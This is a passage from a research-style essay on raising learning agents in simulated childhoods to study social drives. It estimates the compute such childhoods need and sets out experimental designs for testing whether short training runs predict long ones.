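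López and colleagues wrote that MIMo still needed social partners, among other things, and Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) added one in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*. They made eight recordings, each up to 40 seconds long, of an actor in a motion-capture suit holding, rocking and stroking a newborn-sized doll, then replayed her movements with a simulated woman and infant. The program logs every touch on the infant's skin and whether it came from the caregiver, the infant itself or an object. They checked the simulation by putting wet paint on the actor's upper body, and found that it detected most of the places she had touched but missed contact with the head.

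They then replayed the same recordings with a newborn's body and a two-month-old's. The older infant felt more contact on its torso and less on its legs because it fitted differently in the caregiver's arms. The same care therefore gives bodies of different ages different experiences, and an agent raised in a body of fixed size misses this source of change. Because the caregiver is a recording and the infant's body is passive, the system can supply realistic touch for a drive to respond to, but not a relationship.

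### A world that widens

The environment can start small, with one caregiver in one room, then add siblings in the next stage and strangers after that. MIMo's room generator, which randomizes sizes, wall patterns and toys, could create the rooms. Starting simply makes sense because networks often learn faster when tasks gradually get harder. But Parisi and Kanan warn that it is difficult to choose stages that improve learning overall when the world keeps changing.

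A narrow start makes learning easier but may also leave the agent unable to benefit fully from a wider world, as Pawlak's network that began with 2% of the pictures illustrates. A practical compromise is to limit how many companions the agent deals with at once, while varying their behaviour, moods and surroundings as much as real company would. An experimenter also needs a comparison group that is exposed to the whole world from the beginning. Without one, a lasting preference for the first caregiver could come from the drive, the order of events or the narrow start.

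### Placing a short run inside the window

If a drive has its effect only during a certain window of ages, an experimenter could simulate just those ages instead of a whole childhood. But a run at the wrong age would show no effect, and the experimenter might then reject a drive that works.

An invented example shows how large this risk is. A drive strengthens an agent's attachment to its partner by 10 points per million steps between the ages of one and three million steps, and by 1 point per million at other ages. Individual agents vary by about 8 points (one standard deviation), and the experimenter raises 20 agents with the drive and 20 without it. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

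8 × √(2/20) ≈ 2.5

A million-step run inside the window produces a difference of 10 points, four times the standard error, so the drive is easy to detect. A run of the same length just after birth produces a difference of 1 point, too small to distinguish from noise. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,000 agents per group.

Outside the window, a longer run helps only if the period is sensitive rather than critical. If it is sensitive, the drive's effect over seven million steps after the window closes adds up to 7 points, which is just about detectable with 20 agents per group. If the drive has no effect at those ages, running longer or adding agents won't help. So a negative result from a short run could mean either that the drive is useless or that it is useful but was tested too early or too late.

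A run inside the window can also mislead if the agent enters it unprepared. Imprinting needs little preparation, since a chick does it within hours of hatching. But a drive for approval needs an agent that can recognise people and read their reactions, and a fresh network placed at the start of the window can do neither. The experimenter could pre-train the network, at the risk that Nguyen and colleagues describe. A better method is to raise a few agents from birth in long runs, save their full state at regular ages, and start each short run from a saved state. The short runs then take little compute, but the early childhoods still have to be simulated. Copies of one agent also share its history, so twenty copies provide much less evidence than twenty agents raised separately.

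A run that ends when the window closes can show that the agent learned something, but not whether the learning lasts. The mouse studies of social reward also leave this open. Achille and colleagues gave every network 160 epochs of normal training after its period of blur before they measured the damage. A simulated agent needs a similar period of ordinary life after the window, with learning switched on. Otherwise, Byrnes's objection that later experience overrides childhood remains unanswered.

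The shortcut also assumes that the experimenter knows when the window occurs. A designer who wrote the gate or the timetable does, but windows can also arise from the network's own learning, and the program doesn't specify when those occur. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to find such periods during training from estimates of how well the network handles new data. The method is meant to save computing time in ordinary deep learning, and nobody has tried it on a social agent. The direct method, which worked for networks and kittens, is to switch the drive on for a fixed number of steps, starting at a different age in each group of agents, and compare the agents once they are adults. If a window depends on experience, as in chicks, the experimenter should repeat this in each rearing condition, because isolation may have moved the window.

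If a drive produces no lasting attachment, an experimenter can check the result by giving other agents of the same age a strong, simple reward for staying near one partner instead. If those agents form no lasting attachment either, then agents of that age, or in that condition, could not learn from company, and the failure of the subtler drive is not evidence against it.

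## What a simulated childhood costs to compute

The time it takes to raise one agent from birth depends on how many decisions a childhood contains and how quickly a computer can compute them one after another.

### Counting the steps

If the program skips the hours of sleep, the length of a childhood is

steps = years × 365 × waking hours per day × 3,600 × decisions per second

For five years, 12 waking hours a day and 10 decisions a second, that gives

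5 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 788 million steps

At 1,000 steps a second, including the time the agent spends learning, one such life takes about nine days. An experiment testing four versions of a drive with ten agents each needs 40 lives, or about 365 machine-days. That would take about nine days on 40 machines or a year on one.

Most published agents have no fixed number of steps per second, but applying the same rate to them gives a rough idea of how long they have lived.

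| Run | Total steps | Lived time at 10 steps a second | Parallel worlds | Lived time in each world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual birds and fish | 1 million | 28 hours | 1 | 28 hours |
| Mushroom forager without resets | 10 million | 12 days | 1 | 12 days |
| Ant on a changing floor | 400 million | 463 days | 2,048 | 5.4 hours |
| Cooks in repeated kitchens | 10 billion | 32 years | 2,048 | 5.7 days |

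These figures are in 24-hour days, so the 463 days in McCutcheon and colleagues' ant experiment equal about two and a half years of 12-hour waking days. The virtual birds' 1,000-step episodes lasted 100 seconds each.

### Why more worlds do not lengthen a life

Published simulator speeds are usually totals. *GPUSimBench* (2026), a comparison of simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs), uses the standard definition:

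frames per second = (number of worlds × steps in each world) / time taken

Adding worlds can raise the total number of steps per second even if each world runs more slowly. In *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator of small free-flying spacecraft, a single world ran at about 4,500 steps a second on one GPU, while 4,096 worlds together ran at 10.9 million. The speed of each world fell from 225 simulated seconds per real second to 134. At these speeds, five waking years would take about four days in a single world and nearly seven in each of 4,096 worlds running together, not counting time for learning.

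Parallel worlds are therefore very useful for raising many separate agents. If the world were simple enough, all 40 lives in the example above could share one GPU. Parallel worlds are much less useful for raising one agent, because each step of a life depends on the one before, so the computer must simulate the steps in order. Ten thousand worlds, each running at 1,000 steps a second, collect 788 million steps in 79 seconds, but each world covers only about two hours of life. If a stolen meal leads to a week of coldness, none of the copies reaches the end of that week.

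A GPU can be slower than an ordinary processor at simulating one long life. *ReForge* (2026) describes a simulator of video streaming in which one GPU step takes about 3.4 milliseconds, whether it advances one world or 65,536. The GPU has to run about a thousand worlds at once to match one core of an ordinary processor, so a single world would run roughly a thousand times faster on the core. This simulator doesn't model social behaviour, but any simulator with a fixed time for each GPU step has the same problem.

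### Learning from a single stream

A learner that relies on many worlds also has to change when it has only one. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated cooks in 2,048 kitchens and collected 400 steps from each, or 819,200 in total, before each round of learning. An agent living a single life would need nearly two 12-hour days to collect that many steps, so it would have only 962 rounds of learning in five years. If it met its mother on Monday morning, at the start of a round, it would learn nothing from the meeting until Tuesday evening.

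The alternative is streaming reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from each step as it happens and then discards it. Early reinforcement learning worked this way, but the method often fails with neural networks. One odd event can change the network too much because there is no large batch to average it out. Successive events are also similar, so the network can adapt too closely to the last few minutes. Researchers call this failure the "stream barrier".

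Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the size of the changes. Suppose the agent predicts a future reward of 10, and its latest experience suggests 14, so the error δ is 4. An ordinary update changes the prediction by approximately

α × δ × ‖g‖²

where α is the learning rate and ‖g‖² measures how sensitive the prediction is to the weights. With α at 0.1, the prediction rises by 0.4 if ‖g‖² is 1, but by 40 if ‖g‖² is 100, far past the target. Sharifnassab and colleagues first decide what share η of the error to correct, and then set

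α = η/‖g‖²

With η at 0.5, the prediction rises by 2 in both cases. Applying the same idea to the agent's choice of actions means fixing how much one step typically changes the probability of an action.

On simulated bodies, their method usually beat an earlier streaming method, for example by 6,227 points to 4,920 on a humanoid, averaged over 30 runs. It often scored almost as well as methods that store and replay experience. It ran on a single processor without a GPU, while one update of SAC, a widely used replay method, needed more than 100 times as much arithmetic.

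That difference matters a great deal over 788 million steps. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a framework for training simulated robots, calculates its speed by dividing the number of steps by simulation time plus learning time, and this is the right measure for a childhood too. If simulating a step takes 0.4 milliseconds and a streaming update takes 0.1, the childhood takes under five days to compute. With an update that takes 100 times as long at every step, it takes 95 days. In practice the gap in time would be smaller than the gap in arithmetic, because GPUs process large batches efficiently and a replay learner can update less often than once a step.

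The results do not yet show that a streaming learner could manage a childhood. The benchmarks measured performance on one task at a time, and some tasks were divided into episodes, so they did not test whether an agent kept old skills while learning new ones. Sharifnassab and colleagues also warn that an update sized for the present situation can cause large unintended changes in other situations. A learner that stores no old experience has no direct way to correct those changes, which could include forgetting an absent caregiver.

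Streaming also wastes data, since the agent uses each event only once. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) gets more learning from each event by having the agent also predict its own internal picture of the next five moments. On 26 Atari video games, scored so that human performance is 1, this raised one streaming method's typical score after 100 million frames from 0.03 to 0.80, and another's from 0.44 to 0.56. Adding the prediction task alone had made the second method worse, because the two kinds of learning pushed the weights in opposite directions. It improved only after the researchers removed the part of the new update that conflicted with the original one.

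The agents still trained on a few processor cores, but each step took longer. That is probably a good trade in a simulated childhood, where more experience means more days of waiting. But Nilaksh and colleagues did not test whether an agent that learns to predict its world becomes slower to adapt when that world changes, such as when a playmate turns hostile.

A third approach is to use streaming only for the part of life that needs it. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) points out that walking on four legs and handling objects are inefficient to learn from scratch in a stream, so it trains the robot's policy in parallel simulation and then adapts it by streaming. A simulated child could likewise learn to crawl and grasp in thousands of worlds at once, and then begin a single social life. This could save a lot of computation, but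 it would skip the months in which a baby depends on whoever carries it, and early training on convenient data can narrow what a network learns later.

### What the fast simulators leave out

The fastest published worlds contain very little. The spacecraft never touch anything. The cooks move on small grids, receive the whole kitchen as a table of symbols, and have networks with two layers of 128 units. Together, their 2,048 kitchens run 100 million steps in about two minutes, or roughly 400 steps per second per kitchen.

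A social childhood needs at least some of the things these worlds omit. Holding an infant involves soft flesh in constant contact, and the speeds reported in *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator built for surgical robots, suggest how much compute that takes. On one GPU, it ran 2.03 million steps a second across 8,192 worlds when simulating a cart balancing a pole. When simulating a soft object being pushed, it ran 8,860 steps a second, and adding worlds beyond about 512 didn't make it faster. That is about 17 steps a second for each soft world, though a world running alone might go faster.

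Learning to recognise faces and expressions requires a camera and a visually detailed scene. *EnvDreamer* (2026), which generates such worlds in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, caps each world at 120 frames a second to keep the physics stable. One GPU can run three worlds at that speed. At one decision per frame, a childhood of 788 million steps would take 76 days, and extra GPUs would not shorten it because the cap applies to each world.

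The most realistic simulated homes run slower than real time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in which a simulated robot does chores in realistic houses. The simulator takes 30 steps for each simulated second. Six copies on one GPU ran 33 steps a second in total, slightly faster than real time, but each copy ran only about 5.5. At that speed, one copy would take 13.6 years to simulate the waking hours of five years. Shrinking the camera images during development saved only 15% of the time, because most of the computation ran on the CPU.

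The learner can also be too slow. Larchenko and colleagues' robot uses a large pretrained network that takes 116 milliseconds to respond, but a learner making ten decisions a second has only 100 milliseconds for each. The network avoids the problem by planning 30 actions at a time. A child that planned a second of movement in advance would be slow to react when its sister started to cry.

None of these homes has anybody else in it. A capable language model could play a caregiver, but it would be expensive. On 14 of the hardest tasks, Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot, pausing the simulation while the model ran. It did far better than their own network, but an episode took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars. A caregiver like this, active for only five minutes a day, would add about 108 days to the time needed to simulate a five-year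 childhood and, at $20 an episode, roughly $80,000 to the cost. A caregiver that mostly talked, or a smaller model, would take less time and money, so these figures are probably towards the high end.

Money is a smaller obstacle than these delays. Larchenko and colleagues spent about $300 to rent eight machines for 20 hours, or $1.90 per machine-hour. At that price, the 365 machine-days in the first example would cost about $16,000. Simulating forty childhoods in the realistic houses, six to a machine, would cost about $1.5 million, not counting the cost of learning. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but it would still have to wait nearly 14 years for the first simulated child to turn five.

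### Two estimates for brain-like machines

Byrnes has estimated how fast a future AI modelled on the brain could grow up, and so has Jacob Cannell, who proposed raising AI agents in simulated societies. Neither estimate is based on measurements of such a system.

Byrnes compares a chip that switches about two billion times a second with neurons, whose operations he thinks are accurate to about five milliseconds. The chip switches ten million times in that interval. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, the machine would run 1,000 times faster than a person and could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. He adds that the speedup could be much lower or even higher.

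If the upbringing required 3,000 hours of live conversation with people, those hours alone would take 125 days. As a partial remedy, Byrnes suggests that ten copies of the agent each talk to a different person for an hour, after which the programmers merge what the copies have learned. He expects this to teach nearly as much as ten hours in a row, especially if the conversations are about different topics.

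Running ten copies in parallel and merging what they learn seems plausible for facts and vocabulary, but it is less clear that this would work for relationships. If one copy discovers that its partner lied, the other nine can't become more careful until after the merge, and nobody has shown how to merge ten separate changes in attitude into one. Copies could safely talk to different people at once, but they could not divide up a single friendship, because each conversation in it depends on the previous ones.

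Byrnes's estimate also covers only the compute for the mind. A learner that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person needs a world that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, and even the nearly empty spacecraft simulator ran only 225 times faster. In a realistic house, the learner would spend almost all its time waiting for the simulator. The recordings that Byrnes favours would avoid this.

Cannell is more doubtful about speed, arguing in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* that memory is the limit. A GPU of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To use the chip fully, a program has to apply each weight it fetches to about a thousand inputs. Training in parallel worlds supplies those inputs, but an agent living one life supplies only one at a time.

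His figures imply that memory limits a network with a billion one-byte weights to 1,000 decisions a second, because each decision needs a billion bytes. Learning would lower this limit further. A network with ten billion weights could make at most 100 decisions a second. The networks in today's social experiments are far smaller and wouldn't reach these limits.

Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 brain-sized agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if the agents shared the great majority of their skills, concepts and memories. He considers a large speed-up of a single mind "less likely". The waking hours of a five-year childhood would take two and a half years to compute at real-time speed, or 22 hours at Byrnes's speed.

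Cannell's ways of saving compute would also change the experiment. If copies in parallel worlds share what they learn, a young agent might trust or fear a caregiver because of something that happened to another copy. The experimenter could share only vision and language, where sharing is harmless, and keep each copy's attachments and memories of partners separate. Branching saves time only for the years that the copies have in common, so it saves none for groups whose drives differ from birth.

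### The assumptions that matter most

The nine-day figure depends on guesses, some of which matter much more than others. The table changes one guess at a time. The first row uses the measured speeds of the realistic house and the single spacecraft world, and the other rows keep the speed at 1,000 steps a second.

| Assumption | Range | Time for one life |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated seconds per real second | 0.18 to 225 | 13.6 years to 4 days |
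| Decisions per second | 1 to 30 | 22 hours to 27 days |
| Years of childhood | 1 to 18 | 2 to 33 days |
| Waking hours per day | 8 to 14 | 6 to 11 days |

The simulator's speed changes the total computation by a factor of about 1,200, so how realistic to make the room and the companions matters more than any other choice. The decision rate matters next most, but lowering it may reduce computation by less than the formula suggests. A simulator often calculates several small movements of the bodies for each decision, five in the case of the spacecraft, and it has to calculate those movements however rarely the agent chooses. Cutting the rate from ten decisions a second to one therefore mainly reduces the learner's computation.

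The five years are a convention borrowed from human children. A simulated childhood needs to be long enough for the slowest important consequence of an agent's actions to occur several times. If that is a month-long quarrel, one simulated year might be enough. The number of agents affects total compute more than running time. With 20 agents per version instead of ten, the experiment needs 730 machine-days, but enough machines could still finish it in nine days. Partners that learn increase total compute, because a family of four has four networks to update at every step, and they also increase running time unless the machine can update the networks in parallel.

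Extra machines can't speed up successive redesigns of the experiment, because each new version depends on the results of the last. At nine days per simulated life, a team that needs ten attempts to get the drive, the caregiver and the learning rule working together would spend about three months. In the visually rich worlds, where a life takes 76 days, ten attempts would take about two years.

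## How to check whether a short run predicts a long one

A team that redesigns a drive ten times cannot run a full set of simulated childhoods for each version. It will test most versions in short runs and keep the long runs for the few that look promising, so the short run serves as a proxy for the long one. To find out whether it is a good proxy, someone has to put the same drives through both kinds of run and compare the results. Nobody appears to have done this for social drives.

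### Ranks, sizes and reasons

The easiest standard is that short runs rank several variants of a drive in the same order as long runs do, which is enough for deciding which variant to develop further. A harder standard is that short runs also predict the size of each drive's effect. The hardest is that agents in both kinds of run behave alike for the same reasons.

Suppose that short runs rank five variants from 1 to 5, and that long runs rank the same variants 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the formula is

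ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a variant's two ranks and n is the number of variants. Four variants moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That sounds high, but five variants are very few. Two orders drawn at random would agree this well or better in 8 cases out of 120, or one in 15.

The figure can also miss a drive that takes effect late. In this invented example, the score is the share of food an agent leaves for its partner, and the effect is the difference in score from agents with no social drive.

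| Variant | Score in short runs | Score in long runs | Effect in short runs | Effect in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 60% | 62% | +20 | +22 |
| Approval | 56% | 64% | +16 | +24 |
| Sympathy | 50% | 54% | +10 | +14 |
| No social drive | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Reputation | 39% | 52% | −1 | +12 |

These scores give the ranks above. The reputation drive has no effect in the short runs because the other agents have not yet learned who is generous. In the long runs, it has more than half the effect of the nearness drive. A team that dropped every variant scoring below the comparison group would have dropped this drive, and the correlation would not reveal the mistake because the drive's rank changed by only one place.

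Multiplying the short-run effects by about 1.3 predicts the long-run effects of nearness, approval and sympathy to within four points, but it predicts about −1 for reputation, where the actual long-run effect is +12. An experimenter should therefore work out the rule from some variants and test it on others, and the test set should include drives with slow consequences.

Rankings from long runs also vary, because agents with the same drive turn out differently. Repeating the long runs with new random starting weights and correlating the two sets of ranks gives a fair benchmark. If that correlation is only 0.8, a short run whose ranks correlate at 0.8 with those of a long run is about as good a guide as another long run.

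Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues give an example in *Virtually Impossible* of why the reasons for a match matter. After watching a 19th-century pocket watch for a few hours, someone could write a program whose hands turn at the same rates. But the program could not predict what happens when somebody tightens the hairspring, and its hands would keep turning after an unwound watch had stopped.

An experimenter can test whether a short run predicts a long one by changing one thing in the agents' lives and comparing their responses. Suppose that agents from short and long runs both leave 60% of the food for a partner. The experimenter copies them, keeps their learning switched on, and makes the partner equally friendly whatever they do. If the long-run agents start to keep more food and the short-run agents do not, only the long-run agents were sharing to keep the partner's goodwill. The short run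 would then have predicted the long run's score, but not how its agents respond when the partner's friendliness no longer depends on sharing.

### What happens to learners tuned on a short run

The nearest direct evidence is about the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, and not its drives. Researchers usually choose settings by comparing complete runs, a practice called lifetime tuning. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the designer can tune on only the first k per cent of the agent's life. They tried many combinations of settings for that long, then ran new agents for the full lifetime with the best combination fixed. They used two standard learning algorithms, SAC for the walking body and DQN for the rest.

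| World | What changes during the life | Lifetime in steps | Share used for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling balls | Two parts of the agent's view swap places every 10,000 steps | 10 million | 1% |
| Balancing a pole | Nothing | 10 million | 1% |
| A four-legged body | It must run instead of walk from halfway | 1 million | 1% |
| Foraging among coloured items | Some rewards reverse every 150,000 steps | 1.5 million | 20% |

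In all four worlds, agents tuned on the short run did well early and then deteriorated. In the first two, their performance collapsed soon after the tuning period ended. The walking body learned to walk faster than one with default settings, but learned almost nothing once it had to run.

Unfamiliar changes cannot explain all of this. The tuning period in the ball-catching world included ten swaps, so the designers had chosen settings that coped with swaps, though not with the thousand or so in a full life. The pole-balancing world never changed.

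A short test may mispredict a long run because it favours an agent that learns fast and explores little. In the ball-catching world, tuning on 1% of the life selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on the whole life. In the pole-balancing world, the agent tuned on a short run acted at random 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent tuned on its whole life. A short test of social drives might likewise favour a drive that bonds an agent quickly and exclusively to its first companion, which could harm the agent when that companion leaves.

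Tuning on a larger share of the agent's lifetime gave better results, and the share needed for good performance depended on the agent and the world. Mesbahi and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the best combination of settings. Choosing the combination whose worst run was best tended to select slower learning and more exploration than choosing by average score, though it did not prevent the collapse. An experimenter who screens drives in short runs could likewise look at how the worst-off agents in each group turned out.

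They then added remedies for lost plasticity. Most helped, but none was best everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, was the most reliable remedy for balancing the pole, but it failed in the foraging world and under two of the three selection rules in the ball-catching world. Pulling the weights towards their starting values worked best for foraging but made the four-legged body perform worse. A design that keeps slow and fast estimates in separate networks helped in all three worlds where they tried it.

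*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), the later version of this work, reports that all the algorithms succeed equally when they are tuned over the whole lifetime. It finds that algorithms designed for continual learning outperform the standard ones only when tuning covers a fraction of the life. Lifetime tuning can hide a learner's weakness, while tuning on a short run can produce a learner that fails later regardless of its drive. If a promising drive does badly in a long run, the experimenter needs to rule out the learner's settings as the cause. One way is to choose the settings in a few long pilot lives that include none of the drives under test, and then use those settings for every group.

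### Which short-run winners stay ahead

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) compared short and long runs on a much larger scale. The study varied 12 kinds of setting in two agents that played 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 runs. The short runs lasted 100,000 actions and took two to four hours each. The long runs lasted 40 million frames, or about ten million actions, and took one to two days each.

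Most of the best settings in the short runs were not the best in the long runs. One of the settings that changed most was a small constant in the optimiser Adam, whose main purpose is to prevent numerical errors. The values that worked best in short runs did worse in long ones, and vice versa. Few experimenters would have expected this constant to matter, so intuition is not a reliable guide to which features of a simulated childhood depend on its length.

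To measure consistency, Obando-Ceron and colleagues take the distance between each value's highest and lowest rank across conditions, divide it by the largest possible distance, and average the results. A score of 0 means the ranks never change. In the example of the five drives, four variants move one place out of a possible four, so the score is (4 × 0.25 + 0)/5 = 0.2. Like the correlation, this score looks reassuring but doesn't reveal the late drive.

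Their method handles near-ties well. Values whose ranges of results overlap share an average rank, so a swap between two nearly equal variants counts for little. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, can mislead here because it was designed for single scores, not ranges. If the difference between nearness and approval was within chance, their swap in the long runs would not count as a failure of the short runs.

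Because short runs took less compute, the researchers tried more values in them and hand-picked some of those values for the long runs. The results therefore can't show whether any of the omitted values would have done well in a long run. This weakness would matter more in a test of drives. Drug research has the same problem. Kugele and colleagues cite a figure of less than 8% for the share of promising cancer treatments from animal studies that went on to succeed in people. That figure leaves out drugs that failed in animals but would have worked in people, and nobody counts those. An experimenter who wants to know how often short runs reject a good drive has to give some of the rejected drives a long run too, preferably ones picked at random.

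The ranks changed even more from one game to another than from short runs to long ones. The best batch size (the number of stored experiences the agent learns from at a time) in one game could be among the worst in another. So a short run that predicts long ones in a quiet room with one caregiver may not predict them in a crowded room, and the experimenter would have to repeat the check there.

All of this evidence is about settings such as the learning rate. A drive changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so its ranking might be more or less stable between short and long runs than a learning rate's. These results are a reason to check whether short runs predict long ones before relying on them, but they don't show how often a short test of a drive will mislead.

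### Crossing the drive with the length of the run

The basic design has four groups of agents. Two have the drive and two do not, and one of each pair lives briefly while the other lives long. All four take the same final test, in copies of the same room and with copies of the same partners. The disagreement between short and long runs is

(L₁ − L₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

where L and S are the average scores after long and short runs, and 1 and 0 mark the groups with and without the drive. For the reputation drive in the table, this is (52 − 40) − (39 − 40) = 13 points.

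If individual agents vary by about 8 points (one standard deviation) and each of the four groups has 20 agents, the standard error of the disagreement between the short and long runs is 8 × √(4/20), or about 3.6 points. A disagreement of 13 points would stand out clearly, but one of 5 would not, so failing to find a significant disagreement is poor evidence that the runs agree. The experimenter should decide beforehand how much disagreement is acceptable. Even if the measured disagreement is exactly zero, showing that the true one is less than 5 points takes about 41 agents per group. Half of those 164 agents have to live long lives, so the check itself takes a lot of compute.

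Comparing an agent that lives for a million steps in episodes with one that lives for ten million without a reset also confounds length with continuity. To separate the two, a further pair of groups should live for ten million steps in short episodes. If their results match those of the unbroken lives, the resets did little harm and the short runs were too short, so longer training with resets would be enough. The experimenter should also keep the learning rate the same at each age, since a rate that falls to zero by the end of every run would make the short-lived agents settle sooner.

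### Branching and replay

Branching can show at what age a short run starts to predict the long-run effect. The experimenter raises an agent without the drive, saves its full state every million steps, and continues each saved state as two copies, one with the drive and one without. The experimenter measures the difference between the copies after half a million steps and again at adulthood. The short-run and long-run effects then come from the same agents in the same household, which removes much of the chance variation.

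Many copies of one childhood count as a single sample of childhoods. Suppose a drive's effect varies between childhoods with a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance adds about 5 points of noise to each comparison between two copies. With 40 comparisons, the standard error of the average depends on how many childhoods they come from.

| Source of the 40 comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|
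| 1 childhood, 40 pairs of copies | 6.1 points |
| 5 childhoods, 8 pairs each | 2.8 points |
| 40 childhoods, 1 pair each | 1.2 points |

Five childhoods with eight pairs each may be a reasonable compromise, since the early years take a lot of compute to simulate and the copies share them. The copies must draw different random numbers after the branch. Otherwise two copies with the same drive would have identical lives, and the experimenter would mistake a single outcome for a reliable result.

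Replay separates the effect of an agent's experience from the effect of its drive. The experimenter records everything agent A sees and does, then trains a new agent, B, on the recording with a different drive, recalculating the reward for every step. If B ends up resembling A, the experience mattered more than the drive, but if B resembles other agents with its own drive, the drive mattered more.

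The same method can show what a short run lacks. From a recording of ten million steps, the experimenter gives one group of new agents the first million and another group a million taken in excerpts from across the whole life, each long enough to include an act and its consequences. If only the second group behaves like the long-lived agent, the short run was missing some kinds of experience, and better-designed episodes might supply them. If neither group does, the length or order of the life probably mattered.

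B can't learn from A's recording what would have followed actions A never took. If A never stole from its sister, for example, B may wrongly estimate that stealing is worthwhile. B therefore needs some time acting for itself before the final test, and every group should get the same amount.

### Rescue and new partners

A short run that ends in deprivation shows the damage but not whether it lasts. In a rescue design, one group grows up with company, one without it, and one without it until a set age, when the experimenter introduces partners. The fraction of the harm that company repairs is

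R = (rescued − deprived)/(normal − deprived)

If the groups share 60%, 20% and 50% of their food, R is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. Measuring R at several times after the rescue shows whether recovery is continuing. An experimenter who stops after a few thousand steps could report an injury as permanent when it would have healed by the following week.

Rescue also tests the reasons for a behaviour if the experimenter removes the drive for company from some of the deprived agents at the moment of rescue and leaves it in the others. If both groups recover equally, the recovery came from ordinary learning, perhaps because partners help them find food. If only the agents with the drive recover, company itself was probably the reward that led to their recovery.

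Moving an agent to a new household tests whether it has learned something about partners in general or only about its own. The experimenter takes agents with the same drive from short and long childhoods and places copies of each in two households of strangers, one with habits like those of the agent's original family and one with quite different habits. The agents keep learning after the move.

It is useful to measure behaviour on arrival, to see what the agent brought with it, and again several million steps later, to see where it settles. If the two groups differ on arrival but end up alike, a short childhood predicts the adult well enough, as Byrnes's view would suggest. If they stay different in the unfamiliar household, the length of the childhood had an effect that a test among familiar partners could have missed. The strangers should be saved copies, so that both groups meet the same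 ones, but they should keep learning after the agent arrives.

### When the claim is only about the agent

Kugele and colleagues use the pocket watch in a broader argument against studying real people by experimenting on virtual ones. They argue that such research is valid only if virtual and real humans are similar enough in five respects: their control structures (the mechanisms that decide what to do next), their bodies and environments, their evolutionary and personal histories, their social and cultural surroundings, and institutions such as courts. They think the claim that the two are similar enough is currently indefensible. To show the difficulty, they cite the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a fully mapped wiring diagram. Several projects have tried to simulate it, but none has come close to reproducing everything it does.

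The objection applies fully to a claim such as "children share because they have this drive". Researchers can't check the claim by raising children without the drive, so they have no long run to compare the simulation with.

A claim only about agents, such as that those of a certain design grow up to share if they have the drive, is easier to defend. The short run then has to predict another simulation, which the experimenter can run. Both runs use the same learning rule, body and room, so two of the five conditions are mostly met. But history and society still differ, because the long-lived agent has a longer past and its partners have had time to form habits and customs, such as who eats first. Part of the objection therefore still applies.

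Kugele and colleagues recommend judging simulated creatures by how well they meet their own needs rather than by how closely they resemble humans. Researchers would start with simple creatures in simple worlds and gradually make both more demanding. However, how well a creature meets its own needs is a poor test of its social drive, since a skilful thief may do better than a generous agent. The experimenter also has to measure what happens to the creature's partners.

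The comparison with humans becomes relevant again if the purpose is to build machines that live among people. Kugele and colleagues describe the bystander experiments that followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which found that each person feels less responsible in a large group. If an agent grew up in a family of four and always helped a crying sister, that is little evidence of what it would do in a crowd.

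They also argue that researchers must either simulate everything or defend what they leave out. Defending the omissions seems more manageable than they suggest, at least for agents. A researcher who doubts that touch matters can add it to a few runs and see whether the ranking of the drives changes. This test won't work for culture or institutions until somebody can simulate them.

### Outcomes that suit short tests

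How well a short run predicts a long one depends mainly on how long the behaviour's consequences take to appear and whether they depend on other agents' memories.

| Outcome | Is a short test suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near others, imprinting | Yes | The reward follows at once and the behaviour appears early |
| Responding to a partner's distress | Mostly | The partner reacts quickly, but the agent must first learn to recognise distress |
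| Returning favours | Yes, if partners remember them during the test | An agent can judge a partner's habits within a few dozen exchanges |
| Making up after a quarrel | Only if the test outlasts the quarrel | The agent has to experience both the coldness and its end |
| Caring about reputation | No | Third parties need time to notice, remember and react |
| Loyalty to an absent partner | No | The absence has to be long enough for other attachments to compete |
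| Customs and shared roles | No | They belong to the group and can change after its performance has settled |

Short tests are also good at finding drives that go wrong immediately. An agent with a nearness drive might learn to trap its partner in a corner, and a few thousand steps could be enough to reveal that. Finding this early is useful even though the agent might stop doing it over a long life, because the experimenter can fix the drive before starting the long run. By contrast, if a reputation drive has no effect in a short test, the result is uninformative, because the test is too short for the drive to have one.

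Passing a series of short tests does not show that one agent has all the abilities tested. Meinert and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks for continual learning. An agent might imprint in one run, share food in another and comfort a sibling in a third, yet neglect its sibling whenever there is food to share. At least some runs should combine these demands.

Some events are too rare to measure in one long run. For example, an agent might get only one or two chances in its life to betray a partner for a large gain. Branching lets the experimenter repeat that choice in many short tests. Each test has to start from a saved point in the agent's life when the partner already relies on it, since otherwise there would be no trust to betray.
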